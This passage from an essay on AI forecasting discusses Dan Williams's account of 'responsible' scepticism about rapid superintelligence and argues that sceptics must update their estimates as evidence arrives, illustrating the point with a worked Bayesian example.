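In November 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams described a form of scepticism that avoids most of these problems. He divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. A "responsible" sceptic doubts these claims but accepts that AI is improving rapidly. Such a sceptic doesn't deny what AI can already do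 or confidently predict that progress is about to stall.

Williams is broadly sympathetic to this scepticism, but he knows of no decisive argument for it and says sceptics must accept that their opponents might be right. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are about speed and scale. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly and change the world more gradually than the most enthusiastic forecasters expect, but they don't show that those forecasters have the direction wrong. On this view, the disagreement is about how fast and when these changes will happen, which evidence can settle without either side blaming the way the other's minds work.

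However, "directionally correct" is a lenient standard. Forecasters who expected AI to automate AI research within a few years would meet it whether that happened in 2029 or 2060. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" was less vague, because he gave an example of a date with it.

Williams also offers sceptics the starting point that crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is reasonable as long as sceptics revise their estimates when evidence arrives. Someone who gives a forecast a 5 per cent chance of being true, and then sees a result ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false, should move to about 34 per cent. A second, independent result of the same strength should take them to about 84 per cent. If a sceptic is still at 5 per cent after both results, their doubt is as hard to refute as any of Kurzweil's claims.
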